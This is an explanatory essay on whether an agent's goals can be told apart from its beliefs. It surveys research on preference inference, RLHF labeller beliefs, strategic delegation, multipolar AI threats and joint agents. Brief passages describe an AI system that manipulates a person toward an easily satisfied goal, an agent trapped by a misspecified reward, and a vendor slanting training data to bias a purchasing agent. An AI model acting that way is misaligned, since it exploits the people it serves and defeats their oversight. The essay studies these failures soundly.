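In the essay *Why the beliefs/values dichotomy?*, Wei Dai reports that the researcher Vladimir Nesov concluded that if a probability function and a utility function can represent some preferences, so can two probability functions.

In the example, adding 2 to both desirabilities makes them positive, giving 3 and 1. Multiplying each by its probability and scaling the results to add up to 1 gives a second set of probabilities, 0.75 and 0.25. The agent prefers whichever proposition has the higher ratio of second probability to first. The ratio is 1.5 for the good event and 0.5 for the bad one.

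The second set is the same as the table's "new probability" column, but there the numbers were the agent's beliefs, and here they help to express its goal. The two sets can also be mixed. Averaging them gives probabilities of 0.625 and 0.375. If these are the agent's beliefs and the second set stays the same, the ratios are 1.2 and 0.67, which again give the same ranking.

Dai asks why, in that case, people divide their preferences into beliefs and values. The question matters because people think a belief can be wrong in a way that a value can't. Dai mentions Eliezer Yudkowsky's proposal for an AI that would work out what an ideal humanity would want, partly by replacing people's false beliefs while respecting their values. If the division is arbitrary, the AI's choice of what to replace would be arbitrary too.

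One practical answer in the discussion is that an agent with one set of probabilities and a utility function has to update only the probabilities when it receives evidence, whereas an agent with two sets of probabilities has to update both. Another suggestion is that evolution favoured people who share their starting beliefs and differ mainly in what they want, because they can pass on conclusions ("the river is dangerous") without repeating all the evidence. A third commenter thinks probability is the part of preference that people have learned to describe exactly, and utility is the rest.

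Others doubt that the division between goals and beliefs exists. If someone hurts a dog with a hot poker when it barks, it will bark less. One commenter says the dog still values avoiding pain and has learned that barking leads to pain. Another replies that the simplest mechanism would weaken the connections that lead to barking, which changes neither a belief nor a value.

The suggestion about shared conclusions seems the most useful of these, because it gives a reason for the division that doesn't depend on one agent's choices. A firm can compare its estimate of B's failure rate with another firm's and with B's records. It can't do that with 0.625, because that number combines a forecast with a preference. This explains why a designer would want an agent whose beliefs respond to evidence separately from its goal, but it doesn't help an observer find out whether a particular agent is like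 that.

### When the agent may be irrational

So far, the agent has always done what its goal and beliefs recommend. Armstrong and Mindermann (2017) show in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents* that the ambiguity is much worse if the agent can make mistakes.

Armstrong and Mindermann divide an agent into a reward function R, which expresses what it wants, and a planner *p*, which turns any reward function into a policy. The planner contains all the agent's skill, bias and error, including its false beliefs. An observer tries to find R from the policy π = *p*(R) alone. They assume the observer knows the whole policy, including what the agent would do in situations that never arise, so that a failure to find R can't be due to a lack of data.

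Suppose a purchasing agent always buys from whichever supplier is cheapest on average. At least three accounts fit:

| What the agent wants | How it plans |
|---|---|
| Low costs | Perfectly |
| High costs | As badly as possible, always taking the worst action for its goal |
| Nothing | It buys from the cheapest supplier whatever it wants |

In the middle row, −*p* is the planner that does with any reward what *p* would do with the opposite reward. Given −R, −*p* does what *p* would do with R, so it produces the same policy. The last row works for any goal, because we can always define a planner that ignores its reward and follows π.

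Researchers already knew that several rewards can explain the same behaviour. If the agent is perfectly rational, watching it in enough different environments removes most of that ambiguity. If its rationality is unknown, more environments don't help, because the agent that wants high costs but always chooses the worst plan for getting them acts like the cost-minimiser in every environment. Someone who wants to help the agent also has no safe option. Armstrong and Mindermann cite a theorem that whatever the helper does, some reward function makes the helper's loss at least half the largest possible loss.

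#### Why simplicity doesn't help

Armstrong and Mindermann argue that preferring the simplest explanation, the usual remedy for having too many, doesn't pick out the right planner and reward function when simplicity is measured by the length of the shortest program that outputs both.

Any program that outputs a planner and a reward can be made to output the policy by adding an instruction to run the planner on the reward. Another short instruction turns the policy into a silly pair, such as one whose planner ignores the reward, or one whose reward is 1 for doing whatever the policy does. So even if the shortest way to compute a person's behaviour is to simulate their real goals and reasoning, a program for a silly pair is only those few instructions longer. A pair with the opposite goal and the same behaviour needs only two extra minus signs, one on the reward and one in the planner.

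Armstrong and Mindermann also conjecture that the right pair is considerably longer than the silly ones, because it has to specify which of a person's actions are mistakes, and how bad they are. In one experiment, the last digits of people's social security numbers affected how much they would pay for goods. An account of someone's real preferences would have to include how large this effect is for them, and why it seems stronger for chocolate than for wine. If such details took 5,000 bits beyond what the policy contains, and each bit halved a pair's weight, the right pair would start with 2^5,000 times less weight than the silly ones. Even if the conjecture is false, simplicity would still fail to distinguish a goal from its opposite.

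The result depends on the programming language, as Leike and Hutter's dogmatic priors did. In some contrived language, the program for the right pair is the single character "0", but whoever designed that language would have to know the right pair already. Counting running time as well as program length makes no difference, because the silly pairs run about as fast as the policy itself. Requiring the planner and the reward to be equally complicated excludes the examples above, but using one silly pair in half of all situations and another in the rest could still meet that requirement.

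#### Assumptions about people

People infer each other's wishes all the time and often agree, even though choices alone do not reveal those wishes. Armstrong and Mindermann attribute this to shared assumptions about what people are likely to want and what counts as a mistake. They call these "normative assumptions" because no amount of observation could establish them. An observer who builds them in can make progress in inferring what an agent wants.

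This reply works where the assumptions are true and shared, but they vary even among people. Armstrong and Mindermann cite a study in which Americans and Indians gave systematically different explanations of the same behaviour, and another in which people disagreed about which choice between gambles was rational, with some changing their minds after hearing an argument. There is less reason to make these assumptions about a purchased program. People rarely want the opposite of what they pursue, because such people would not survive long. The same might be true of a program trained to succeed at something, but that depends on how the developer trained it, which a customer who distrusts the developer has to check separately.

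Assumptions that are too strong are also dangerous. Many methods assume that people choose the best option apart from random slips. An observer using such a method would mistake a smoker who wants to quit for one who wants to smoke, and would grow more certain with each day of watching.

#### Evidence beyond conduct

An observer might also look inside the agent. Armstrong and Mindermann imagine a poker player, Alice, who holds two kings and has a full house. Her opponent Bob can beat her only if he holds the two remaining tens, which is unlikely, but he has been playing very confidently. Alice calls. She may want to win his money, or she may want to flatter him by letting him win.

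One program for Alice estimates her chance of winning from the cards and calls if it is above half. Another estimates it from Bob's behaviour and calls if it is below half. In this hand, the Alice who wants money thinks she is ahead and the Alice who wants to lose thinks she is behind, so the reversed goal and the reversed belief cancel out and both programs call. Reading the program shows which goal and belief produced the call.

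Looking inside a program separates its goals from its beliefs only if the names in the program mean what they seem to mean. Someone has to establish, from how the program uses it, that the variable called "chance of winning" is an estimate of the chance of winning. The parts of a brain or a neural network don't come with names, so looking inside helps a great deal only if one can interpret what is there.

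A system that misreads an agent can end up manipulating it, which is worse than failing to help. Armstrong and Mindermann describe a system that can change a person's behaviour, as manipulative advertising does mildly, and that assigns a small probability to the changed behaviour expressing what the person really wants. Suppose the system expects a value of 10 from serving the person as they are. Pushing them towards a goal that is very easy to satisfy would be worth 1,000 if that were their real goal and 5 if it were not. At a probability of 1%, pushing them has an expected value of 0.01 × 1,000 + 0.99 × 5 = 14.95, which is more than 10, so the system does it.

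### Allowing for particular mistakes

A middle course is to assume that the agent pursues its goal rationally except for a short list of known failings. Evans, Stuhlmüller and Goodman (2016), in *Learning the Preferences of Ignorant, Inconsistent Agents*, allow for false beliefs, random slips and one kind of inconsistency, called hyperbolic discounting. Someone who discounts this way might prefer $110 in 31 days to $100 in 30 days, but switch to the $100 when day 30 arrives and they can have it immediately.

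Their agents walk through a small town to find lunch. One takes the shortest route to a vegetarian café but stops to eat at a doughnut shop on the way. This fits someone who prefers the café, fails to foresee the temptation and gives in. Someone who simply preferred doughnuts would probably have gone to a nearer branch of the same shop. Another agent takes a longer route to the café that avoids the doughnuts, as someone who knows their own weakness might.

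The model uses Bayes' rule to find which combinations of preferences, beliefs, discounting and randomness make the observed walk likely, and it can keep more than one. If a noodle shop on the longer route has closed, the second agent might also have wanted noodles and not known about the closure. The walk is then evidence of a strong liking for noodles if the agent thought the shop was open, and gives no information about that liking if it did not.

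Evans and colleagues compared the model with human judges. They had 31 people explain the first walk and 40 explain the second, without knowing what the agent believed. For each walk, the people's three leading explanations were the same as the model's. Both the people and the model rated false beliefs and plain preferences above temptation. In another experiment, 50 people saw an agent eat doughnuts twice and visit the café once. The model put the probability that the agent preferred the café at 59%, and 54% of the people agreed that it did, with a margin of error of 7 points.

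That last figure is compatible with an even split, so it only weakly supports the claim that people sometimes infer a preference for something other than the more frequent choice. All three experiments test whether the model's inferences match people's. Nobody could check whether either the model's or people's inferences were right, because the agents were drawings with no real preferences. Evans and colleagues say finding a better standard than human judgement is a priority.

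The list of failings lets a modeller assign probabilities to a set of explanations, instead of being left with an unlimited number and no probabilities. For the purchasing agent that keeps buying from A, the explanation could be that it thinks badly of B, that it likes A, or some of each. The probabilities would depend on how common the modeller thought each failing was to begin with.

### Choosing between records of what happened

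So far, the agent has acted before knowing the result. We can learn more by showing people what happened and asking which result they prefer. *Choice Between Partial Trajectories* (Marklund and Van Roy, 2024) studies this for AI systems that learn a goal from people's choices. A trajectory is a record of successive situations and actions, and a partial one ends before all the consequences have occurred.

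The most common method assumes that people prefer the record with the higher total reward so far. Marklund and Van Roy give an example where this seems wrong. A robot has to reach treasure quickly, and each step reduces its reward by 1. One record shows a single step to the left, away from the treasure, and the other shows two steps towards it. The first has the higher total reward, −1 against −2, but most people would choose the second because it leaves the robot closer to the treasure. Someone who believes that the left edge of the map connects to the right edge might choose the first.

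They therefore assume that people add what they expect to happen next. The score of a record that ends in situation *s*_T is

r(*s*₀, *a*₀) + r(*s*₁, *a*₁) + … + r(*s*_{T−1}, *a*_{T−1}) + V(*s*_T)

where r is the reward for each step and V is the total that the person expects after the record ends. They call this the bootstrapped return. The goal is in r and the beliefs affect only V, which may be completely wrong.

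The two parts can be separated because V counts only once, at the end. If two records end in the same situation, V cancels, and the choice between them depends on r alone. Marklund and Van Roy prove that r and V can be separated in general under two axioms. The first is that some reward function expresses the person's preferences over whole futures. The second is that the person prefers one record to another exactly when they prefer the future they imagine following it. Those imagined futures must all come from one picture of how the world works, in which the starting point makes no difference in the long run. Then in *any* pair (r, V) that fits all the choices, r expresses what the person wants.

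This result is much stronger than one would expect from the scaling argument, because the data are different. A record shows both the state of the world and what the person received, so choosing between records resembles ranking Karni and Schmeidler's pairs of a state and a prize.

Suppose each purchasing agent compares two records, "paid A 100, goods arrived" and "paid B 80, goods arrived". The misinformed agent prefers the second, since its doubts about B no longer matter, while the agent with the hidden preference worth 25 prefers the first. Distinguishing the misinformed agent from the one that multiplies utilities by 57/7 takes a different pair: paying 100 in a month when B would have failed, and paying 200 in a month when B would have delivered. The misinformed agent prefers to pay 100. The other agent prefers to pay 200, because it counts that 100 as about 814.

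But the records have to show everything that matters to the agent. An agent that suspects that B causes untraceable losses would still avoid records with B in them, and the learner would mistake this for a dislike of B. Marklund and Van Roy assume that the person's reward depends only on situations they observe, which they call a strong assumption and hope to relax.

A test of the method used two simulated people who want a robot to reach one corner of a five-by-five grid. One wrongly believes that the robot can pass through a wall and come out on the opposite side, and so rates every corner highly. The method recovered the same reward function from both, but it needed about 15,000 choices between short records to reduce the typical error to 0.1 on a scale from 0 to 1, which is a lot for a grid of 25 squares. Learning was slower when expectations about the future weighed more heavily, and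 faster when all the records ended in the same place.

The guarantee also depends on how people really choose. Another model, the cumulative advantage, supposes that people judge each action by how far it falls short of the best one, according to their own beliefs. Marklund and Van Roy work out when a learner with unlimited data would recover the right goal:

| How people choose | Learner assumes reward so far | Learner assumes cumulative advantage | Learner assumes bootstrapped return |
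|---|---|---|---|
| By reward so far | Yes | No | Yes |
| By cumulative advantage | If their beliefs are true | If their beliefs are true | If their beliefs are true |
| By bootstrapped return | No | No | Yes |

The bootstrapped return is the safest assumption for a learner. But if people judge actions by how wise the actions seem to them, their false beliefs end up in the learned goal whichever model the learner uses. Simulating people who follow the formula can't show which row describes real people.

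#### When beliefs end up in the goal

*Misalignment from Treating Means as Ends* (Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy, 2025) considers a learner that mistakes some of what people expect from a situation for what they value in it. Someone who picks vegetables over ice cream may like vegetables, or may dislike them but want to be healthy. An assistant that mistakes the second case for the first will cook more vegetables when it should look for healthier ice cream.

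They prove that a slight confusion can produce the worst possible result. In their example, an agent waits until it gets a chance to prepare for something. Preparing gives a reward of −1, and the agent can then collect a large reward, after which the wait begins again. Suppose the large reward is 100 and the chance comes up once in 100 steps on average. An agent that always prepares and then collects earns an average of 99 every 102 steps, or about 0.97 per step. Now suppose the agent has learned a reward of 5 for preparing instead of −1. Under this learned reward, preparing forever earns 5 per step, while going on to collect the 100 earns only about 1.03 per step. So the agent prepares forever, and its true reward is −1 at every step.

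This happens for any fixed degree of confusion, however small, if the final reward is large and rare enough. The theorem covers only this example, but Marklund and colleagues expect similar trouble wherever the best situations are hard to revisit and a promising but unpleasant situation is easy to stay in. They also prove that when people choose between single steps by judging their bootstrapped return, the common learning method learns V instead of r from those choices.

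For the purchasing agent, this means a false belief can become a goal. Suppose the people who train it wrongly think that B fails 30% of the time, and they compare records that stop when the order goes out. They expect an order with A to cost 100 and one with B to cost 110. A learner that takes their choices at face value will score an order with A 10 points higher for its own sake. Correcting the agent's estimate of B's failure rate afterwards wouldn't change that score.

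One could try to remove the effect of the trainers' beliefs on their feedback. *Modeling Human Beliefs about AI Behavior for Scalable Oversight* (2025) assumes that the learner knows everything about how a person produces feedback, including the person's beliefs, except the goal. The feedback then determines the goal up to an ambiguity that the paper describes exactly, and for some models of the person's beliefs the ambiguity disappears. Compared with Marklund and Van Roy's approach, this allows beliefs to take a more general form but requires the learner to know in advance how they work.

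Those beliefs also include beliefs about the agent. *A Descriptive and Normative Theory of Human Beliefs in RLHF* (Dandekar, Deshmukh and colleagues, 2025) studies labellers who compare a quick drive along a cliff edge with a slow drive far away from it. The quick drive is better for a perfect driver but much worse for a clumsy one, so the right answer depends on how well the agent will drive after training. In simulations, training usually went best when the labeller correctly estimated how clumsy the agent was. But for an agent that moved at random 10% of the time, a labeller who assumed perfect driving got a better result (3.11) than one who knew about the random moves (1.47).

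Dandekar and colleagues then showed people a video of a simulated car driving either safely or badly, and asked them to compare other drives. Each group had 46 people after the researchers excluded those who failed attention checks and balanced the groups. People who saw the bad driving chose cautious drives more often than those who saw the safe driving. The effect was small, and neither group differed significantly from people who saw no video. The analysis also used only answers that people gave with extremely high confidence. The evidence is modest, but it fits the assumption that people's choices reflect their beliefs.

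Dandekar and colleagues recommend showing labellers typical examples of what the agent does, and warn that a selective set of examples could steer their answers. Similarly, a vendor who wanted the purchasing agent to favour supplier A could show labellers a few of supplier B's worst months, record their honest choices, and train the agent on those choices.

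## Delegates chosen for their beliefs

A vendor who slants an agent's beliefs usually does so at the customer's expense. But the party that appoints an agent can also gain from the agent's errors, and may choose the agent because of them. Economists call this party the principal and the agent the delegate. They usually assume that a principal steers a delegate with incentives, which amounts to giving the delegate a goal. Some economists have found that a well-chosen belief can also steer a delegate.

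### Rewarding a manager for sales

A principal can do better with a delegate whose goals differ from its own. Vickers (1985), in *Delegation and the theory of the firm*, describes a firm A deciding whether to enter a market that firm B monopolizes. Once A has entered, B earns more by sharing the market than by fighting, so A expects no fight and enters. But if B's owners have already handed control to a manager who would fight anyway, A stays out, and B keeps its monopoly without having to fight.

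In *Equilibrium Incentives in Oligopoly*, Fershtman and Judd (1987) apply this reasoning to firms that compete by choosing how much to produce. The owners care only about profit, but each can pay a manager based on a mix of profit and sales revenue, with weight α on profit and 1 − α on revenue.

Suppose two firms make the same product at a cost of 30 per unit, and the price is 90 minus their total output Q. If firm 1 makes q₁ units, its manager maximises

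α(90 − Q − 30)q₁ + (1 − α)(90 − Q)q₁ = (90 − Q − 30α)q₁

A manager with α = ½ therefore acts as if each unit cost 15. When the rival makes q₂ units, this manager's best output is (90 − 15 − q₂)/2, which is 7.5 units more than a profit-maximiser would make. The rival's manager knows this and cuts production to keep the price from falling too far.

| Firm 1's manager | Firm 2's manager | Outputs | Price | Profits |
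|---|---|---|---|---|
| Profit only | Profit only | 20 and 20 | 50 | 400 and 400 |
| 50% profit, 50% sales | Profit only | 30 and 15 | 45 | 450 and 225 |
| 60% profit, 40% sales | 60% profit, 40% sales | 24 and 24 | 42 | 288 and 288 |
| Profit only | 60% profit, 40% sales | 16 and 28 | 46 | 256 and 448 |

If only one owner rewards sales, that owner gains 50. But the other owner can do the same, and when each chooses the best contract given the other's, the result is the third row. Both owners then earn less than if neither had rewarded sales, though an owner who went back to rewarding profit alone would earn even less, 256.

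The contract helps only if the rival knows about it. If the rival's manager expected an ordinary competitor and kept producing 20 units, a manager with α = ½ would produce 27.5, and the firm would earn about 344 instead of 400. Fershtman and Judd assume that the managers know each other's contracts. They argue that repeated dealings would eventually reveal the contracts, and that owners would want them known.

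### Hiring an optimist

Now suppose that owner 1 pays only for profit but hires an optimist who thinks the price will be 105 − Q. The optimist maximises (105 − Q − 30)q₁, which is the same as (90 − Q − 15)q₁. The optimist therefore makes the same choices as the manager with half their pay tied to sales, although someone who inspected the optimist's goal would find only a wish for profit. If the rival knows about the optimism, the firms again produce 30 and 15, and owner 1 earns 450.

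The match depends on the cost of production. If the cost rose to 40, the manager with the sales bonus would act as if it were 20, and the optimist as if it were 25. The optimist's belief also conflicts with the evidence, because the optimist expects a price of 60 and gets 45. The advantage lasts only if the optimist can attribute such disappointments to bad luck.

In another respect, a belief may be the better commitment, because an owner can't cancel a sincere belief as easily as a sales bonus. Once the rival has settled on 15 units, owner 1 could earn about 506 by making 22.5 units instead of 30, so the owner has a reason to cancel the bonus in secret. A rival who suspects this won't cut production in the first place.

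Englmaier (2011), in *Commitment in R&D tournaments via strategic delegation to overoptimistic managers*, finds that firms racing to innovate also gain from hiring optimistic managers. In his model, all firms hire them, which lets the firms escape a rat race. How much optimism suits the firms depends on how risky the race is. He says a manager's type may substitute for a contract, and he reaches the same conclusion in a model where firms invest in cutting costs before they compete on quantity.

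Kyle and Wang (1997), in *Speculation Duopoly with Agreement to Disagree*, find a similar effect in financial markets. Two traders have private information about an asset. A trader who overrates their own information trades more heavily, and a rival who knows this trades less. The overconfident trader may earn more than the rational rival, and more than they would have earned by being rational. When two funds each choose a manager, under some conditions both hire overconfident ones, even though both would be better off if neither did.

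Kyle and Wang's result goes against an older view that markets drive out irrational traders, which *Overconfidence and Market Performance* traces back at least to the economist Armen Alchian in 1950. The result requires rivals who know about the overconfidence and adjust to it. A single trader in a large market has no such influence, so the result doesn't show that overconfidence is generally profitable.

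The results for managers also depend on how firms compete. When firms sell somewhat different products and compete on price, an owner wants the rival to raise its price, so Fershtman and Judd find that owners pay managers to keep sales low. A manager who overestimates demand would set a higher price, so the same mistaken belief can help an owner under either kind of competition, whereas the sales bonus has to become a penalty under price competition. Englmaier and Reisinger (2014), in *Biased Managers as Strategic Commitment*, also find that owners want managers with an aggressive bias in both cases. But Choi (2025), in *Biased Managers and Endogenous Delegation*, models price competition and finds outcomes in which only one of the firms delegates to a biased manager. These theoretical results show that owners could have a reason to hire managers for their false beliefs, but they don't show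 how often owners do so.

### Advisers who disagree

A principal may want a delegate with different beliefs even when there is no rival to influence. *Opinions as Incentives* (Che and Kartik, 2009) studies a decision-maker who relies on an adviser for evidence. The two want the same thing but may openly disagree about what is likely to be true. The adviser can work to find evidence, and can hide what he finds but not falsify it.

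Suppose the head of a firm has to order stock, and her loss is the square of the gap between her order and demand. She expects demand of 100, with a standard deviation of 10. If her adviser manages to carry out a survey, it will measure demand with a standard error of 5. She would then order 0.8 times the survey's figure plus 0.2 times her original 100, and her expected loss would fall from 100 to 20.

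An adviser who also expects demand of 100 gains 80 from a survey, before counting his effort. An adviser who expects 110 gains more, because he expects the evidence to bring her closer to his view. She expects it to bring him closer to hers. He thinks that without a survey she will order 10 too few, which adds 10² = 100 to the expected loss. With a survey, he thinks she will order only 2 too few, which adds 2² = 4. So he gains 80 + 100 − 4 = 176, and works harder.

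The disagreement also gives him a reason to hide survey results. Suppose she orders 100 whenever he reports nothing, and the survey result is 97. If he told her, she would order 97.6. He would like her to order 99.6, and 100 is closer to that, so he pretends that the survey failed. He would hide any result between 95 and 100.

She anticipates this, so she orders less than 100 when he reports nothing. If she expects him to succeed three times in four, she orders about 99 after hearing nothing, and he hides results between about 94 and 99. Che and Kartik call her reaction a prejudice. It gives him another reason to work, because by his own reckoning his loss from failing to find evidence is now about 21 larger.

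In this example, the decision-maker loses little when the adviser hides results. If disagreement raises his chance of success from 50% to 75%, her expected loss falls from 60 to about 41. It would have fallen to 40 if he had told her everything.

Che and Kartik prove that a decision maker can always do better with an adviser whose opinion differs slightly from hers than with one who agrees with her. When the difference is very small, the harm from hidden evidence is negligible compared with the benefit of the adviser's extra effort. They don't prove that larger differences are better. If the adviser's effort were fixed, she would do best with someone who agreed with her.

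#### Why a different goal is not as useful

Suppose instead that the adviser expects demand of 100, like her, but wants orders to exceed demand by 2. After any survey, he wants her to order 2 more than she would, as does the adviser who expects 110. If he put in the same effort, he would hide the same results. But he doesn't expect a survey to change her mind in his favour, because he thinks she will order 2 less than he wants with or without one. If she could see the survey's result herself, he would gain only 80 from it.

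So the two advisers differ in how hard they look for evidence, even though they would report it in the same way. A decision-maker who saw only their reports could not tell the altered goal from the altered belief.

A different goal can still add to the effect of a different belief. If we ignore hidden evidence, an adviser who expects 110 and wants orders to exceed demand by 5 gains 256 from a survey. Che and Kartik call such a person a zealot, because he expects the evidence to support what he already wants. A skeptic, who expects 110 but wants orders to fall 5 short of demand, gains only 96.

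These benefits disappear if the decision-maker lets the adviser place the order himself. As Che and Kartik point out, he then has nobody to persuade and no prejudice to avoid. The adviser who expects 110 would order 110, and would gain 80 from a survey, just as an adviser who agreed with her would. Someone choosing an agent for its beliefs therefore has to decide whether the agent will advise or act.

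### Agents that meet each other

Jesse Clifton's essay *Equilibrium and prior selection problems in multipolar deployment* considers parties with different interests who each deploy an AI system to act for them. The parties have agreed on a measure of overall welfare, and each system is to maximise it and punish any system that doesn't.

Even this agreement leaves two things open. One is which of several acceptable patterns of behavior the systems will follow. In one of Clifton's games, two players could take turns getting their way, for averages of 1.75 and 0.5, or follow a lopsided schedule that earns each about 0.9. A system that expects one pattern may do very badly against a system that expects the other.

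The other is which prior each system should have, especially about what the other systems want and can do. Clifton calls this the prior selection problem and illustrates it with a threat. One system, the Threatener, demands resources from another, the Target. Some Threateners can commit to carrying out their threats and others are bluffing, and the Target can't tell which kind it faces.

Suppose the Target would lose 20 by giving in and 100 by suffering the threatened harm. The Target gives in if it thinks there is more than a 20% chance that the Threatener is committed. A Threatener that can commit will do so only if it expects the Target to give in.

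| Threatener thinks the Target's probability is | Target's actual probability | Result |
|---|---|---|
| 30% | 30% | The Target gives in and loses 20 |
| 10% | 10% | The committed type makes no threat |
| 30% | 10% | The Target refuses and the Threatener carries out the threat |

The last row is the worst outcome for both. It happens because the Threatener is wrong about the Target's beliefs, even if both are right about their own and each other's goals. In Clifton's model, a shared prior always prevents this outcome.

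But the parties have reasons not to share a prior. The Target's owner would like to deploy a system that takes threats lightly, as long as Threateners know it, because then nobody would bother to threaten it. Hiring an optimist to frighten a competitor uses a belief in the same way. Clifton doubts that the systems could report their probabilities and average them, because the Target would understate its own. He suggests that the parties agree in advance on a rule that turns the evidence both systems have seen into one probability, for example by choosing the value that best fits the evidence.

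Clifton derives the condition under which a threat goes wrong in this one model, and he borrows a standard result that repeated games have many stable patterns of conduct. He conjectures, reasonably, that AI systems will have different priors unless their developers coordinate, and that developers could coordinate on priors for the most dangerous situations alone. He also speculates that a system might decide whether to use such a procedure by estimating how far the other system's prior differs from its own.

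One commenter thought the talk of priors added little, because the essay contained no theorems and the real problem was that each system doesn't know who its partner is. On this view, parties who could coordinate completely would just build one system. Another replied that there are good reasons to have several, such as avoiding a single point of failure or too much power in one place, and that parties may be able to agree on only a fraction of what their systems will encounter. The second commenter also noted that systems can hold well-defined beliefs about each other without a common prior if they agree on what is possible. Clifton answered that theorems could be proved in this framework, and that the formal treatment at least shows that the problem remains even when everyone reasons perfectly.

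The first commenter's description seems more general, and Clifton grants that systems might even disagree about which game they are playing. But "you don't know your partner" doesn't suggest a remedy, whereas developers could agree on a rule for setting one probability.

#### Learning about a rival from its conduct

*Weak identifiability and its consequences in strategic settings* (Clifton, 2021) shows why systems might not learn the truth about each other, even with experience. In the ultimatum game, a Proposer offers to split a sum of money and a Responder accepts or refuses. If the Responder refuses, neither gets anything. People often refuse offers they consider unfair.

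In Clifton's example, the Responder regards any offer below 40% as unfair. It refuses an unfair offer if it is less than *F* + *I*, where *F* is how much the Responder dislikes being treated unfairly and *I* is how much it expects to gain later from a reputation for toughness. *F* is part of its goal, and *I* comes from a belief about the future. A Responder with *F* = 0.15 and *I* = 0.05 refuses everything below 20%, and so does one with *F* = 0.05 and *I* = 0.15. Observing more of these games won't distinguish them, because their choices depend only on the sum of *F* and *I* and so don't reveal the goal and the belief separately.

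The difference matters when both sides know they will never meet again and nobody is watching. *I* then drops out, so the first Responder accepts anything above 15% and the second accepts anything above 5%. A Proposer who is 90% sure of facing the second can offer just over 5% and expect to keep 0.9 × 95% = 85.5%. Either Responder would accept just over 15%, but that offer leaves the Proposer only 85%. So the Proposer makes the low offer, and if the Responder is the first kind, both get nothing.

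Clifton says he chose these numbers to produce a failure, and a Proposer who started with even odds would have made the safe offer. But the example shows that more data from ordinary encounters doesn't help. Rivals can also make the problem worse by deliberately hiding which kind they are. For example, a Responder that expects to gain from a tough reputation wants others to think it simply hates unfairness.

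### One agent for two parties

Parties could avoid these encounters by building one agent together, but they would then have to decide what to do when they disagree about the facts. *Utilitarian Aggregation of Beliefs and Tastes* (Itzhak Gilboa, Dov Samet and David Schmeidler, 2004) gives the example of two gentlemen who agree to fight a duel because each is confident of winning.

Suppose winning is worth 1 to each man, losing is worth −5, and not fighting is worth 0. If each puts his own chance of winning at 90%, each expects 0.9 − 0.5 = 0.4 from the duel and prefers to fight. An agent that always did what both parties preferred would therefore arrange the duel. But fighting is worthwhile only for a man with more than a five-in-six chance of winning, and no single belief about who will win gives both men that chance.

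Gilboa and colleagues conclude that the parties' agreement on an act should bind their joint agent only when they also agree on the relevant probabilities. They show that, under this restriction and some standard assumptions, the agent should use a weighted average of the parties' utilities and a separate weighted average of their probabilities. The agent then has one goal and one set of beliefs, both different from those of either party.

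Critch assumes the opposite, that the parties' agreement counts even if their reasons conflict. He calls a joint policy efficient if no other policy would be better for one party without being worse for the other, with each party judging by their own beliefs. In his example, Alice and Bob own a robot that will divide a cake. Each values half the cake at 20 and the whole cake at 30. Alice thinks there is a 90% chance that the cake will look red to the robot's sensors and a 10% chance that it will look green, while Bob thinks the reverse.

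The robot could always split the cake, which is worth 20 to each. But both would prefer a robot that gives Alice the whole cake if it looks red and Bob the whole cake if it looks green, because each expects 0.9 × 30 = 27 from this.

No fixed compromise between their goals produces that policy. Whatever the colour, the robot splits the cake if it gives Alice's utility a weight between one third and two thirds, gives her the whole cake if the weight is higher, and gives Bob the whole cake if it is lower. Critch checks the borderline weights, where the robot is indifferent between two divisions, and shows that breaking the tie by colour doesn't help enough.

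The efficient robot instead updates the weights as it observes, multiplying each party's weight by the probability that party assigned to what the robot saw. If Alice and Bob start with equal weights and the cake looks red, the weights become 0.9 for Alice and 0.1 for Bob. Giving Alice the whole cake then scores 0.9 × 30 = 27, while splitting it scores 0.9 × 20 + 0.1 × 20 = 20.

Critch proves this in general by imagining a hidden coin tossed at the start. Heads means that the world works as Alice thinks and the robot ought to serve Alice, and tails means the same for Bob. An efficient policy for the two parties is then the best policy for a single agent that is unsure how the coin landed and updates its view of the coin by Bayes' rule. If the parties have the same beliefs, no observation favours either of them, so the weights never change.

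The consequences could surprise the parties. Suppose two firms share a purchasing agent that initially gives them equal weight, and one firm thinks supplier B fails 5% of the time while the other thinks 30%. If one of B's first twenty deliveries fails, the first firm's weight becomes about 55 times the second's. The agent should then favour the first firm in every decision, including those unrelated to B, such as which firm gets scarce stock.

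This makes it hard to separate the joint agent's goal from its beliefs. An inspector who found the agent giving one firm 55 times the weight of the other would have to check its past observations and both firms' original beliefs to tell whether someone had tampered with its goal. A designer could give the agent a fixed goal, but only as a state-dependent utility that serves Alice in worlds where the coin landed heads and Bob in the others.

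#### Whether the parties should want this

Alice and Bob would both sign up for the robot that bets, as Critch says, but the example has the same structure as the duel. Whatever the true chance that the cake looks red, their expected utilities add up to 30 under the betting policy, compared with 40 if the robot splits the cake. If red and green are equally likely, each can expect only 15, and both would do better by sharing. An outsider who thought the odds were close to even would advise them against the bet.

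Whether to count their agreement depends on why they disagree. If they have seen the same evidence, understand each other's reasons and still disagree, overruling them means replacing their judgement with somebody else's. Critch assumes they have reached this point. He notes that if one has information the other lacks, they should trade it before settling on a policy.

He lists other gaps. Efficiency alone doesn't make a policy acceptable, since a robot that served only Alice would also be efficient. A party may misstate its beliefs to get a better deal. The party losing influence has a growing reason to abandon the arrangement, so the agent needs protection from its owners.

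### Voting on goals and betting on beliefs

In *Shall We Vote on Values, But Bet on Beliefs?* (2013), the economist Robin Hanson proposes futarchy, a form of government designed to keep goals and beliefs apart. Voters elect representatives, who define a measure of national welfare. Speculators then bet on how high that measure will be if the government adopts a proposed policy, and how high if it doesn't. The organisers cancel the bets whose condition isn't met. If the market clearly expects more welfare with the policy than without it, the policy becomes law.

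Futarchy as a whole comes close to passing the swap test. Representatives can replace the measure of welfare, and the same speculators will bet on the new one using what they already know. Futarchy resembles Armstrong's pairing of a modest AI with an Oracle, but it doesn't rely on one supplier of beliefs. Anyone who thinks a price is biased can make money by correcting it. People who disagree can also bet their own money against each other, so the government has less reason to change whose interests it favors, as Critch's robot does.

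A wealthy group could try to get a policy adopted by betting heavily on it. Hanson replies that better-informed traders can profit from such bets, which attracts people to bet the other way. He, Ryan Oprea and David Porter tested this in a laboratory market where they rewarded some traders for pushing the price in one direction, and the prices were no less accurate. This is encouraging for markets with many informed traders, but it is weaker evidence about a market on an obscure regulation that few people understand and that matters a great deal to one company.

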